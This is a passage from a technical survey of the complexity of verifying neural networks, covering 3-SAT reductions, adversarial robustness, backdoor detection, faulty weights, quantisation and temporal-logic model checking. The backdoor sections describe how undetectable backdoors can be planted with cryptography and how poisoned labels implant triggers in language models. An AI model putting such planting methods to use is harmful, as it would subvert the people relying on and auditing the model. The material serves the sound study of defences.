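The network accepts any real numbers, so the proof must show that fractional inputs cannot produce an output of $m$ when no true-or-false assignment satisfies the formula. We round each input to 1 if it is above $\tfrac12$ and to 0 otherwise. If the rounded assignment makes a clause false, all three of its literals are false. An input that rounds to 0 gives $\alpha_a=0$, and one that rounds to 1 gives $\alpha_{\neg a}=0$, so the clause's sum is 0 on the original input. Every other clause adds at most 1. The output is therefore at most the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies, which is at most $m-1$ if the formula is unsatisfiable.

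A simpler network that used $z_a$ and $1-z_a$ as the two values would not have this property. With every input at $\tfrac12$, each clause would sum to 1.5, which the cap would reduce to 1, so the network would count every clause as satisfied. For example, the eight clauses that contain all combinations of "a or not a", "b or not b" and "c or not c" cannot all be satisfied, but the network would output 8.

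The translation takes linear time, so a fast reachability tool would also be a fast 3-SAT solver. A formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses becomes a network with 12,001 units, which is tiny by current standards.

The same network can be used to prove that checking robustness is hard. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if the output is above $m-\tfrac12$ and "no" otherwise. With every input at $\tfrac12$, the output is 0 and the answer is "no". If each input may change by up to $\tfrac12$, it can take any value between 0 and 1, and some allowed change makes the answer "yes" exactly when the formula has a solution. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is therefore NP-complete, and deciding whether the classifier is robust around a data point is coNP-complete. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves this for inputs with a fixed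 number of bits, as in image files, and for several ways of measuring the size of a change.

### The first proof and its repair

Guy Katz and colleagues stated the theorem in the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. The theorem is correct, but Sälzer and Lange found a gap in each half of the proof.

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed a failing input and ran the network on it, but they did not show that a short one exists. To prove hardness, they needed a small subnetwork that forces each input close to 0 or 1. They used $\max(0,\varepsilon-x)+\max(0,x+\varepsilon-1)$ for a small $\varepsilon$, and claimed that for $x$ between 0 and 1 its value is at most $\varepsilon$ only if $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. But the value is at most $\varepsilon$ for every $x$ in that range, so the subnetwork excludes nothing. At $x=2\varepsilon$, for example,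 the value is 0.

Sälzer and Lange replaced it with $\max(0,\tfrac12-x)+\max(0,x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12$, which is 0 only at $x=0$ and $x=1$. Katz and colleagues repaired the hardness proof differently in an extended version of their paper, but that version still had no bound on the length of the guessed input.

Sälzer and Lange also showed that very simple networks are enough for NP-hardness. One of their networks has a single hidden layer and one output:

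$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_i-\tfrac12\right| \;-\; \sum_{\text{clauses}}\max\bigl(0,\;1-(\text{sum of the clause's literals})\bigr)$$

The literal "a" has the value $x_a$ and "not a" has the value $1-x_a$. All inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the query is whether the output can equal $n/2$. Each term in the first sum is at most $\tfrac12$ and reaches it only if $x_i$ is 0 or 1. When every $x_i$ is 0 or 1, each clause subtracts 1 if all its literals are false and nothing if it is satisfied. The output therefore equals $n/2$ only at a true-or-false assignment that satisfies every clause. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so the network has $2n+m$ hidden units, or eight for the example formula.

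Reachability also remains NP-hard when every weight and constant is −1, 0 or 1. The same holds if −1 and 1 are replaced by any negative and any positive rational number.

### Approximate answers

The smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer is hard to compute exactly, so one might settle for an estimate. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the true value would be enough for many purposes.

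Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, ruled out such a guarantee for perturbations measured in the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all inputs. They proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the smallest successful perturbation within a factor of $(1-o(1))\ln n$, where $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

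Their proof starts from the set cover problem, which is to find the smallest number of sets that together contain all of $n$ elements. The network has one input per set, all starting at 0, and raising an input almost to 1 selects its set. The output becomes positive only if the selected sets cover every element. With 100 sets, selecting one means raising its input above 0.99. If the smallest cover has 10 sets, a successful perturbation must have a total size of more than 9.9, and 10 is enough. A good estimate of the smallest perturbation would therefore be a good estimate of the smallest cover, and earlier work had shown that finding such an estimate is NP-hard.

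Weng and colleagues state the theorem with $n$ as the number of neurons, but use it in the proof for the number of elements. They also count each maximum or minimum over many values as a single node, although each takes several ReLU units. If ReLU units are counted instead, the factor is smaller by a constant but still grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so no fixed factor is achievable.

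Estimating the largest output is harder still. Suppose we pass the output $M$ of Wurm's network through one more unit, which computes $\max(0,\,M-(m-1))$. The new output reaches 1 if the formula has a solution and is 0 everywhere otherwise. An estimate of the maximum within any factor, even a million, would distinguish the two cases. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that approximating the maximum within any factor is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

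These theorems rule out a guarantee for all networks, but they still allow good estimates for particular ones. Weng and colleagues' own fast method gave proven lower bounds on the smallest perturbation, and on small networks these bounds were within a factor of two to three of the exact value.

### Small and narrow networks

A network with few inputs has fewer activation patterns than its number of units would allow. With $d$ inputs, the $n$ units of the first layer divide the input space into at most about $n^d$ regions, and each further hidden layer can divide every region again in the same way. Froese and colleagues list all the regions and solve a linear program in each. For $h$ hidden layers, this takes time proportional to $n^{hd}$ times a polynomial, which is polynomial if both the depth and the number of inputs are fixed.

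Fixing only the number of inputs or only the number of layers is not enough to make the problem tractable. It is NP-hard for one hidden layer with many inputs, and also for one input with many layers. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that it is NP-complete even with a single input and four units per layer.

A polynomial with a large exponent may also be of little use. For five inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units each, $n^{hd}$ is $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$. Froese and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better than listing the regions if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. New 3-SAT algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so the proof no longer establishes that lower bound. Froese and colleagues also gave evidence, under a weaker assumption, that no algorithm can confine the exponential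 growth to a factor that depends only on the number of inputs, with the rest of the running time a fixed polynomial.

### Random noise on the weights

Perhaps hard networks are hard only because their weights fit together exactly, as in the constructions above. If so, adding a little random noise to each weight should make them easy. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs is exponentially slow on some carefully built examples, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that it is fast on average after a little random noise is added to the numbers in any example.

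*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that no such theorem holds for all ReLU networks unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third. Most complexity theorists believe that NP is not contained in BPP. In the paper's model, an adversary first chooses the network. Every weight and constant then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005, and the result is limited to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded to a fixed number of binary digits. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial average running time over this noise for every starting network, NP would be contained in BPP.

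The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, at most three connections into each hidden unit, and original weights between −1 and 1.

Ordinary reductions fail under noise. If a formula's best assignment violates only one clause, the largest output changes by a fixed amount, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with a solution from formulas in which every assignment violates at least 10% of the clauses.

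The network uses four ReLU units per clause, and its largest output is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses an assignment can satisfy. For 600 clauses, the largest output is 200 if the formula has a solution and at most 180 if it belongs to the second group. The verifier must decide whether the output can exceed 190, so the margin is 10 on either side. The noise typically moves the output by at most about 5.4, whatever the input. For $m$ clauses, the probability that the noise changes the correct verdict is at most $e^{-m/8}$. A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore distinguish the two groups of formulas almost every time.

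In a numerical check, Soltanalian compared this construction with one whose margin stays fixed as the network grows. This construction tolerated almost the same noise level at every size, while the noise the fixed-margin one could tolerate fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when the network became 128 times larger.

The theorem concerns networks that an adversary has chosen, so it does not show that trained networks are usually hard to verify. It also does not settle whether much larger noise would make verification easier. However, the slight randomness of trained weights can't by itself explain why verification often works in practice.

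### Why attacks succeed and what their failure means

Attackers routinely find adversarial examples for trained networks, although deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Most use the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each input and takes about as much computation as a few forward passes. The attack changes the input slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to a failure, moves it back into the set of allowed inputs if it has left, and repeats.

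This works well on the rough brake network. If the attack starts with both scores at 50, keeps the first score at 10 or above, and subtracts the gradient at each step, it finds a failing input after about 80 steps. Random testing would need far more draws. The failing region is tiny, but the output slopes down towards it from almost everywhere.

Trained networks often seem to have such slopes, perhaps because training also follows gradients. Marro and Lombardi compared attacks with an exact solver on image classifiers small enough for the solver to find the true smallest perturbation. The smallest perturbation found by any of seven attacks was on average only 2% to 5% larger than the true minimum. Nobody can make this comparison on networks too large for exact solvers.

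In the worst case, gradients do not help. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) used the theorem of Katz and colleagues to show that finding the perturbation that most increases a network's loss is NP-hard. Wurm's 17-unit network shows how a gradient attack gets stuck. Around the input $(0,0,0)$, the first clause contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, and small changes to the input affect neither. The gradient is zero, so the attack has no direction to follow, although changing one input to 1 would succeed. From $(0.4,0.4,0.4)$, the gradient leads back towards this flat region.

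On any network of this kind, the gradient only pushes an input further from $\tfrac12$, so it never changes a variable from false to true or back. Each random start therefore amounts to guessing an assignment. For the example formula, six of the eight assignments are solutions, so a few restarts are enough. For a formula with 50 variables and one solution, each start has about a one in $10^{15}$ chance of success, so a million failed attacks would provide almost no evidence about whether a failing input exists.

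The input found by a successful attack is a certificate that the network can fail, but failing to find such an input doesn't prove that none exists. Marro and Lombardi list several defences that later attacks broke, including defensive distillation, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated in 2016. Small changes to existing attacks were often enough to break these defences.

A proof of safety has to cover all activation patterns that the allowed inputs can produce. Complete verifiers use branch and bound to rule out many patterns at once, but sometimes a huge number remain. If every robust network had a short proof of robustness that a program could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

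Training a network to be robust is even harder in the worst case. The designer has to find some set of weights for which all perturbations fail, so the problem combines a "some" with an "all" that follows it. Marro and Lombardi proved that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even if the network only has to be robust around a single input.

They also showed that a defender can reverse the asymmetry by checking each input when it arrives. Their method, Counter-Attack, runs an attack on the incoming input and certifies the answer only if it finds no input within a distance $\varepsilon$ that gets a different answer. With an exact attack, nobody can fool the system with a change of size $\varepsilon$ or less. An attacker who may make larger changes has to find a misclassified input that is more than $\varepsilon$ away from any input with a different answer.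 This problem is hard for the second level of the hierarchy, while the defender has to solve an NP-hard problem for each input. A heuristic attack would be faster, but it could miss a nearby change of answer and certify an input that isn't robust.

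## Backdoors, faulty weights and finite precision

The reachability problem assumes one unknown input, known weights and exact arithmetic. Small changes to these assumptions can change the problem's complexity class. The problem gets harder if an attacker may have planted a trigger or if the weights may contain errors, but rounding usually does not change the class.

### Reading the class from the quantifiers

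Wurm classifies verification questions by writing them as sentences of real addition. These sentences can contain real variables, sums with fixed rational coefficients, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", and the quantifiers "for some" and "for all", but not products of variables. The formula for a ReLU unit uses "or" to join the linear constraints for "on" with those for "off". Joining the formulas for all units with "and" gives a description of the whole network whose length grows linearly with the network's size. The extra variables for the units don't add a quantifier alternation, because the input determines their values.

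Eduardo Sontag proved in *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985) that how hard such sentences are to decide depends on how their quantifiers alternate. Deciding a sentence is NP-complete if it has only "for some" quantifiers and coNP-complete if it has only "for all" quantifiers. With $k$ alternating blocks of quantifiers, the problem is complete for the $k$-th level of the polynomial hierarchy. Guessing an activation pattern and solving a linear program handles the case of a single block.

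Some requirements compare two inputs but still need only one kind of quantifier. For example, a disk assistant's brake should be monotone, meaning that raising a warning score never lowers the output. The rough brake network isn't monotone, because raising the first score from 0 to 50 while the second stays at 50 lowers the output from 49.93 to 49.69. Checking monotonicity in general is coNP-complete, because the property must hold for all pairs of inputs.

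| Question about a ReLU network | Quantifiers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Does some allowed input produce a bad output? | some | NP-complete |
| Is the output monotone in a given input? | all | coNP-complete |
| Is the output exactly the same whatever the private inputs are? | all | coNP-complete |
| Does some trigger force a given answer on all inputs? | some, all | complete for the second level |
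| Does every input have a nearby one with a different answer? | all, some | in the second level, hardness open |
| Does every output for one group of people lie close to some output for another group? | all, some (in both directions) | in the second level, hardness open |

The table includes two versions of the privacy question: one requires the network to ignore private inputs exactly, and the other tolerates small differences. The tolerant version is more useful, because a trained network will almost never ignore private inputs exactly. Anything in the training data that correlates with them leaves a trace in the weights. However, the best known upper bound for the tolerant version has an extra alternation, which places it one level higher.

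### A trigger that works on every input

A backdoored network behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixels, that makes it give an answer chosen by the attacker. In Wurm's version of the detection problem, the verifier receives the network, the position of the patch, a finite list of values for each pixel in it, and the target answer. It must decide whether some choice of values from these lists makes the network give the target answer for all values of the other inputs.

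A proposed trigger is short and checking it is in coNP, so the problem belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. To prove hardness, Wurm reuses the network that counts the satisfied clauses of a formula and adds a classifier that outputs "no" when the count is below $m-\tfrac12$, where $m$ is the number of clauses. The patch covers the inputs for some of the variables. A trigger sets those variables, and it forces "no" exactly when no assignment to the remaining variables satisfies the formula.

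If the clauses are "a or b" and "a or not b" and the patch covers only $a$, then setting $a$ to false is a trigger, because either value of $b$ satisfies only one clause and the count stays below 1.5. Setting $a$ to true satisfies both clauses, so it isn't a trigger. For larger formulas, deciding whether a trigger exists is a standard complete problem for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

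A robustness verifier can check one trigger at a time, so 512 queries cover every 3-by-3 patch of black or white pixels. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are about $4.7\times10^{21}$ possible triggers. A scheme could use each answer to choose the next query, but no such scheme can always finish after polynomially many queries unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Most complexity theorists consider this collapse unlikely, because it would mean that a polynomial-time program with the help of an NP solver could solve every problem in the hierarchy.

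The proof relies on pixel values coming from a finite list. If trigger values can be any real numbers, the attacker can set an input to $\tfrac12$, which makes both "a" and "not a" count as false. The clause "a or not a" is always true, so its network has no trigger with values 0 and 1, but the value $\tfrac12$ gives a count of 0 and forces "no". 8-bit pixels come close to $\tfrac12$ with 128/255, but the proof can be repaired for them by making the units steep enough that 128/255 already counts as fully true. No slope is steep enough for all real numbers, and it remains open whether the problem with real-valued triggers is also hard for the second level.

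Wurm suggests that this explains why detection tools that use gradients to search for triggers sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. These tools search over continuous values, including some that no real input can take. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a one-variable formula rather than an experiment with such a tool.

The formal question also differs from what an investigator wants to know. A planted trigger that fails on one image in a thousand does not count as a backdoor, but a network that gives the target answer to every input counts as having one, even if nobody tampered with it. Allowing occasional failures would require measuring the share of inputs on which a trigger works, which is a counting problem.

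Alternating quantifiers also arise without backdoors. *Computational Complexity of Soundness Verification for Neural Networks* (Sirri, 2025) studies networks trained to solve 3-SAT. Such a network is sound if all formulas it accepts have some satisfying assignment. Checking this is complete for the "all, some" half of the second level, even though a sound network may reject formulas that have solutions.

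### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether anyone can produce networks whose backdoors are hard to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can do so under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

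They proved two main theorems, which differ in what the bank can inspect:

- If the bank can only query the classifier, any classifier can have an undetectable backdoor, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ.
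- If the bank can also read all the weights and the training data, the theorem covers particular training methods that choose the first layer at random and train only the output layer. No polynomial-time algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honest one, assuming that certain problems about lattices are hard. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A similar result for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer uses a different assumption.

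These theorems and Wurm's don't imply each other. Wurm's concerns the hardest networks and triggers that work on all inputs, and its completeness result needs no cryptographic assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues' result concerns networks that a trainer can generate routinely, and the change that triggers the backdoor may depend on the input. The result rules out only fast detection, so a complete verifier given exponential time could still find the small change that flips an answer.

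The second theorem limits fast verifiers that are sound but not complete. Such a verifier can never certify a backdoored network as robust to changes as large as the backdoor's, because every input to that network has a nearby input with a different answer. If it regularly certified honest networks from the same training method, its results would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. It must therefore fail to certify nearly all of the honest networks too, however robust they are.

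This consequence doesn't automatically extend to large modern models, whose developers train all the layers by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result for random features a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training. They also describe defences that don't require detecting the backdoor. The bank can supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the company used them. It can also average the classifier's answers over noisy copies of each input, which works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor.

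How the backdoor enters the network also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, attackers can't teach it to the model through poisoned labels.

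Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using inputs of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacked models applied the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, an input was a trigger if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. Neither the attacked models nor the defenders did better than chance on new inputs under this rule, although the models had memorised many of their training examples.

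The defender's main difficulty is therefore obtaining examples of triggers. When Kaneko used an existing search tool to find them, defenders could reconstruct rules that required up to eight particular strings to appear together, though they usually needed more examples than the attacker did. When the rule required ten strings, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, control the random numbers, or tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key.

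### Errors in the weights

So far the weights have been known constants. In practice, radiation or a deliberate attack can flip bits in memory, and analog chips store every weight with a small error. A verifier must then decide whether some weights within the tolerances, together with some allowed input, produce a bad output.

This question belongs to the *existential theory of the reals*, written $\exists\mathbb{R}$, which covers questions about whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The question has only one kind of quantifier, but that doesn't make it NP-complete, because each weight multiplies the output of an earlier unit, both are now unknown, and sentences of real addition can't express a product of two unknowns. $\exists\mathbb{R}$ contains NP and lies inside PSPACE.

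A network with three uncertain weights and no ReLU units shows what goes wrong. The weights $p$, $q$ and $r$ can each lie between $\tfrac12$ and 2, and the only input is fixed at 1. Four units output $p$, $q$, $r$ and the product $r\cdot p$. Suppose the output is bad when three equations hold:

$$r=q,\qquad r\cdot p=1,\qquad q+q=p.$$

Together they give $p^2=2$, so the only bad value of $p$ is $\sqrt2$, which is irrational. In ordinary reachability, if any input fails, then some failing input has only polynomially many digits. Here the only faulty weights can't be written exactly as fractions, so a verifier can't simply guess them and check them.

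Wurm uses the same kind of network to prove that the problem is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete even without ReLU units. When the weights are known, the earlier verification questions about such networks are linear programs and therefore in P. The problem remains $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete even if the tolerance shrinks at any fixed polynomial rate as the number of weights grows. For example, the tolerance could be one over the square of the number of weights, which is one millionth for 1,000 weights. For ReLU networks, proving that no combination of errors and inputs causes a failure is complete for the complementary class, $\forall\mathbb{R}$.

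This differs from Soltanalian's theorem about noise, in which random noise changes the weights once and the verifier then receives the changed weights. Here the verifier has to cover all possible errors. Adding the weights as variables to a verifier built on linear constraints won't work, and neither will any other translation into a mixed-integer linear program of polynomial size, unless $\exists\mathbb{R}$ equals NP.

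The theorem fits analog chips better than digital ones. A digital weight has finitely many possible values, so a guess at the faulty weights is short. Once the weights are fixed, the problem is ordinary reachability, which is in NP, so the whole problem is in NP too. The networks in the hardness proof also use some weights in two places, as convolutional networks do, and the proof defines bad outputs by exact equations. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when each weight has its own tolerance and appears only once, or when only one weight is faulty.

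### Finite precision

Computers store the inputs and weights of a network with a limited number of bits and round after each operation. Developers often *quantise* a trained network, reducing its precision further, for example to 8 bits per number, so that it needs fewer computing resources. Rounding can change whether a network meets its specification. If the rough brake rounds its output to one decimal place, the counterexample 9.994 becomes 10.0 and the brake meets its specification.

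Whether rounding also changes the complexity class depends on the specification and on how the problem states the precision. A linear specification consists of linear inequalities, as in the reachability problem. A bit-vector specification can also apply "and", "or" and "not" to the individual bits of inputs and outputs. The precision may belong to the network, whose weights already have that format, or it may be a separate number, written in binary, that tells the verifier how many bits to use. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, give these classes:

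| Arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | not applicable |
| Precision belongs to the network | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Separate bit width, fixed-point numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate bit width, floating-point numbers with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate bit width, general floating-point numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME |

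When the precision is part of the network, proving membership in NP is simple. A failing input takes about as many bits per number as the weights do, so the verifier can guess it, run the network with rounding and check the output. This argument fails when the bit width is specified separately, because a width of 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits to write but means that each input number has a million bits. For linear specifications, Alsmann and colleagues still obtain NP-completeness, assuming that converting the weights to the chosen format takes polynomial time. That is a substantial assumption for very large widths, since writing 1/3 to a million binary places takes a million bits.

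Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) prove the PSPACE-hardness result in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*. They start from formulas with alternating quantifiers over true-or-false variables and store a whole truth table in a single number. For the statement "for every $a$ there is some $b$ that differs from $a$", the network outputs the constant 01, which lists both values of $a$, and its input supplies a two-bit number for $b$. The specification requires the two numbers to differ in every bit, which the input 10 achieves. Bitwise operations check all the rows of the table at once. With 30 "for every" variables, each number needs $2^{30}$ bits, or about a billion, although the width takes only 31 binary digits to write.

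The proof of this theorem needs both the bit-vector specification language and enormous numbers whose width is written compactly. It therefore provides no evidence that verifying an 8-bit network is in a harder class than verifying the same network with exact weights, although readers often take the theorem to mean that quantisation raises verification from NP to PSPACE. Henzinger and colleagues encouraged that reading by attributing the extra hardness to the quantised networks, since satisfiability of the bit-vector formulas alone is in NP. They also noted that their specification language is richer than most applications need. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the hardness to the language instead, but in their own table verification with bit-vector specifications remains NP-complete when the precision is part of the network, so the language isn't enough by itself.

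Verification can also be PSPACE-complete at low precision for a different reason. A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a social network, and in each layer every node combines its own values with those of its neighbours. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard for linear specifications even with three bits per number. The specification covers graphs of every size, and a counterexample may need exponentially many nodes. If each node reads from two neighbours, the output after 60 layers can depend on more than $10^{18}$ nodes. With fixed limits on the number of layers and neighbours, counterexamples stay small and the problem is in coNP.

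## Verifying every run of a system that acts over time

A system that acts over time can have infinitely many runs, some of which never end. Model checking uses an algorithm to decide whether every run of a system model satisfies a specification. This is possible when the model has finitely many states, because a long run must revisit states, so searching the states covers every run.

### From a formula to a search for a loop

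A model checker receives a transition system, which consists of states, the allowed steps between them, and the atomic propositions that hold in each state. Suppose the disk assistant has four states. From *idle*, it either stays there or, when a user asks for a report, moves to *request* and then to *scanning*. If the disk changed during the scan, it scans again. Otherwise, it moves to *answering* and then back to *idle*.

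The specification is "every request eventually gets an answer", or $\mathbf{G}(\neg r \vee \mathbf{F}a)$, where $r$ holds only in *request* and $a$ only in *answering*. A monitor can't settle this rule from a log, but a model checker can, in four steps:

1. Negate the formula. All runs satisfy the rule exactly when no run satisfies its negation, $\mathbf{F}(r \wedge \mathbf{G}\neg a)$, which means that at some point a request arrives and no answer ever follows.
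2. Translate the negation into a Büchi automaton, a small machine that reads a run state by state. Here it has two states, "waiting" and "unanswered". It can stay in "waiting" whatever happens, or move to "unanswered" at a request, and it can remain there only as long as no answer comes. It accepts a run if it has some way of reading the run that visits "unanswered" infinitely often.
3. Form the product, whose states are pairs of a system state and an automaton state. A step leads from one pair to another if both the system and the automaton can take it.
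4. Search the product for a cycle that the system can reach and that contains an accepting automaton state.

The product has eight pairs, six of them reachable, and the pair (*scanning*, unanswered) has a step back to itself. This cycle violates the rule, and the path to it is a counterexample in which the user makes a request and the assistant scans forever, perhaps because another program keeps writing to the disk. If a programmer limits the assistant to three scans per request, the cycle disappears. Every path through "unanswered" then ends at an answer, and because there is no accepting cycle, the rule holds for all runs.

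### The cost of a long formula

For longer formulas, a program has to construct the automaton. The construction in RWTH Aachen's lecture slides is closely related to the table for checking a log, whose columns show which parts of the formula hold at each step. An infinite run has no last column to work backwards from, so the automaton guesses each column and checks it against the next one. For example, if a column has a 1 for $\mathbf{X}\varphi$, the next column must have a 1 for $\varphi$.

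These local checks miss one kind of error. Suppose $\varphi$ holds at every step and $\psi$ never does. A run whose columns all have a 1 for $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ still passes every check, because a column may have that 1 whenever $\varphi$ holds and the next column has the 1 too. The automaton therefore accepts only if, for each subformula $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$, infinitely many columns have a 1 for $\psi$ or do not have a 1 for $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$.

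A formula with $m$ parts has at most $2^m$ possible columns, and these are the automaton's states. The search for a cycle takes time proportional to the size of the product, so the whole method takes time proportional to the number of system states and steps, times a factor exponential in the formula's length. A system with ten million states and the two-state automaton above give 20 million pairs, which a laptop can handle. For the same system, a formula with 20 parts can need about a million columns, giving about $10^{13}$ pairs.

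Most specifications are short, and engineers mainly care how the required computation grows with the system. Schmitz (2015), in *Basics of Model Checking*, distinguishes combined complexity, where both the system and the formula can grow, from data complexity, where the formula is fixed. Checking a fixed LTL formula takes time linear in the size of the listed system.

A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete when the formula can grow. Katoen (2019), in *Complexity of LTL Model Checking*, explains why polynomial memory is enough. If some run violates the specification, one such run consists of a path to a pair in the product followed by a loop back to that pair. Both parts may be exponentially long, but a program can guess them one step at a time and discard the earlier steps. It needs to store only the current pair, the pair where the loop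 began, a step counter, and a record of which "until" formulas the loop has used and fulfilled.

For a system with a million states and a formula with 20 parts, the path may have about a trillion steps, but the program can store these records in fewer than 200 bits. Real computers can't guess, but Walter Savitch proved that a systematic search can replace the guessing and use at most about the square of the memory the guessing program uses. His method is the same search by halves that finds paths between states of the assistant.

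The hardness proof has to show that a long formula can make even a small system hard to check. The RWTH Aachen slides start with an easier result, based on the problem of finding a Hamilton path, which visits every node of a graph exactly once. The nodes become the system's states, and an extra state gives the run somewhere to stay after the last node. For each node $v$, the formula contains the condition

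$$\mathbf{F}v \wedge \mathbf{G}(\neg v \vee \mathbf{X}\mathbf{G}\neg v),$$

which requires the run to visit $v$ and never return. Some run satisfies all these conditions exactly when the graph has a Hamilton path. Finding such a path is NP-complete, so LTL model checking is at least coNP-hard. With 20 nodes, the system has only 21 states, but there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders in which a run might visit them.

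To prove PSPACE-hardness, one can describe a whole computation in the same way. For any machine that uses at most $p$ memory cells, the system writes arbitrary symbols in blocks of $p$, and each block could be a snapshot of the machine's memory. The system needs only a few states per cell. The formula then singles out the runs that are real accepting computations. It requires the first block to be the machine's starting memory, each block to follow from the previous one, and an accepting state to appear eventually.

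The last condition is short because a machine changes its memory only where its read-write head is. If $p=100$, each symbol depends only on the symbols 101, 100 and 99 positions earlier, and the formula can express this with about 100 "next" operators in a row. The computation may run for $2^{100}$ steps or more without making the formula longer. A fast LTL model checker could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

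Properties written in weaker languages are easier to check. Schmitz shows that if formulas can use "eventually" and "always" but not "next" or "until", finding a bad run is only NP-complete. In *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*, Demri and Schnoebelen (2002) looked for other restrictions that lower the complexity, partly to explain why LTL model checkers work in practice.

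Computation tree logic (CTL) avoids the exponential factor for systems whose states are listed explicitly. Its formulas describe what happens on some run or on all runs from a given state, so a model checker can work out which states satisfy each part of a formula, starting with the smallest parts. The total time is proportional to the size of the system multiplied by the length of the formula.

The choice between "some run" and "all runs" needs care because it can change whether a system passes. Schmitz gives the example of a server that may ignore requests forever but still passes if "eventually" means only that an acknowledgement remains possible. The four-state assistant also passes on that reading, since it can always answer after its current scan. It fails a check that uses the CTL operator for "on all runs, eventually", because it can scan forever without answering.

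### The cost of a short description

The other source of PSPACE-hardness is a system description much shorter than the list of the system's states. This often happens when programs run side by side, because the number of combined states is the product of the numbers for each program. Ten background tasks with 64 states each can be described by listing 640 states, but together they have $64^{10}=2^{60}$ combined states. Computer scientists call this growth the state explosion problem.

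This is the same number of states as for the assistant with 60 bits of memory, so a full search would again take about 36 years and 144 petabytes. The two-state automaton for the request rule doubles both figures. A thousand computers in parallel would cut the 36 years to 13 days, but another ten bits of memory would cancel the gain.

Cheng's *Complexity Results for Model Checking* proves that polynomial memory is enough to check LTL and CTL properties of systems whose state space is at most exponentially larger than their description. The standard algorithms would need exponential memory for such systems. One example is a kind of Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places that each hold at most one token. A net with $n$ places can have $2^n$ states, and model checking it is PSPACE-complete in either logic.

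Even a simple specification can be hard to check when the system has a short description. A program can simulate any machine with $p$ memory cells, one step at a time. The rule "never reach the accepting state" then fails exactly when the machine accepts, so a verifier for this one rule could be used to solve every problem in PSPACE.

| Specification | System given as a list of states | System given as a program or circuit |
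|---|---|---|
| One fixed LTL formula | Polynomial time | In PSPACE, and complete for some formulas |
| Any LTL formula | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any CTL formula | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |

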